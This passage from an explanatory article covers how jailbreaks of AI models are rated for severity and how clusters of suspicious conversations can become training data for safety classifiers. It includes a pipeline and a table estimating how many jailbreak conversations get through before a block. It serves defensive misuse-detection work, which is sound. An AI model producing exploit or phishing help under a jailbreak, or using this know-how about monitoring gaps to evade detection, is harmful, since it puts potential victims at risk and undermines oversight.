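- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If the score is zero, the jailbreak is rated 0 and the scoring stops.
- Breadth is how many different attacks it helps with. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
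- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Reviewers can raise the initial level, for example if the company has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

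Clusters could supply evidence for two of the axes. If many unconnected accounts use the same technique, it is evidently easy to find. If the technique appears in conversations about phishing, ransomware and stolen passwords, it is broad. An expert would still have to examine the model's output to judge capability gain. A sinister tone wouldn't raise the score on any axis, so a cluster labelled "amorality" could be less urgent than one full of exploit code written in a professional tone.

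### From a cluster to a classifier

Clustering is too slow to protect anyone during a conversation, but it can supply examples for the classifiers that do. The route would look like this:

1. Software clusters recent conversations, and a reviewer picks out a group that looks suspicious or has grown quickly.
2. The reviewer reads a sample and checks whether the accounts are connected. If the group turns out to be novelists or a popular app, the process stops here.
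3. A language model writes variations of the confirmed jailbreak, together with harmless requests that look similar.
4. The company retrains a classifier on both and tests it on ordinary traffic and on older jailbreaks.
5. The new classifier starts blocking the jailbreak and also scans stored conversations for cases that the cluster missed.

The harmless look-alikes in step 3 are important. Without them, the classifier might learn to block everyone who writes about a domineering character.

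Anthropic has published evidence for parts of this process. Its rapid-response test covers steps 3 and 4, but red-teamers supplied the jailbreaks, so the test didn't involve finding them in traffic. Zhang and colleagues report that misuse found through self-assessment helped improve other classifiers. Anthropic also says it used what it learned from each case in its September 2026 misuse report to strengthen its safeguards, but it hasn't said how often the process started with a cluster.

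The speed of retraining matters less than it might seem. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 successful conversations a day, a reviewer needs one day, retraining and testing take about two and a half hours, and deployment takes two days. If the reviewer spots the campaign in the first clustering run, the number of conversations that get through depends mostly on how often the company clusters:

| Clustering | Average wait for the next run | Time until the block | Conversations that get through |
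|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 6.6 days | 6,600 |
| Nightly | 0.5 days | 3.6 days | 3,600 |

Halving the retraining time would prevent only about 50 conversations. Banning the known accounts as soon as the reviewer confirms the campaign would prevent about 2,100, unless the attackers have spare accounts ready.

Pogorelec notes that conversations from businesses that use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can't be used to train models or classifiers, and that Anthropic's staff can't read them. If one of these businesses discovers a new jailbreak in its traffic, its security team has to describe the technique well enough for Anthropic to recreate it before other customers can benefit.
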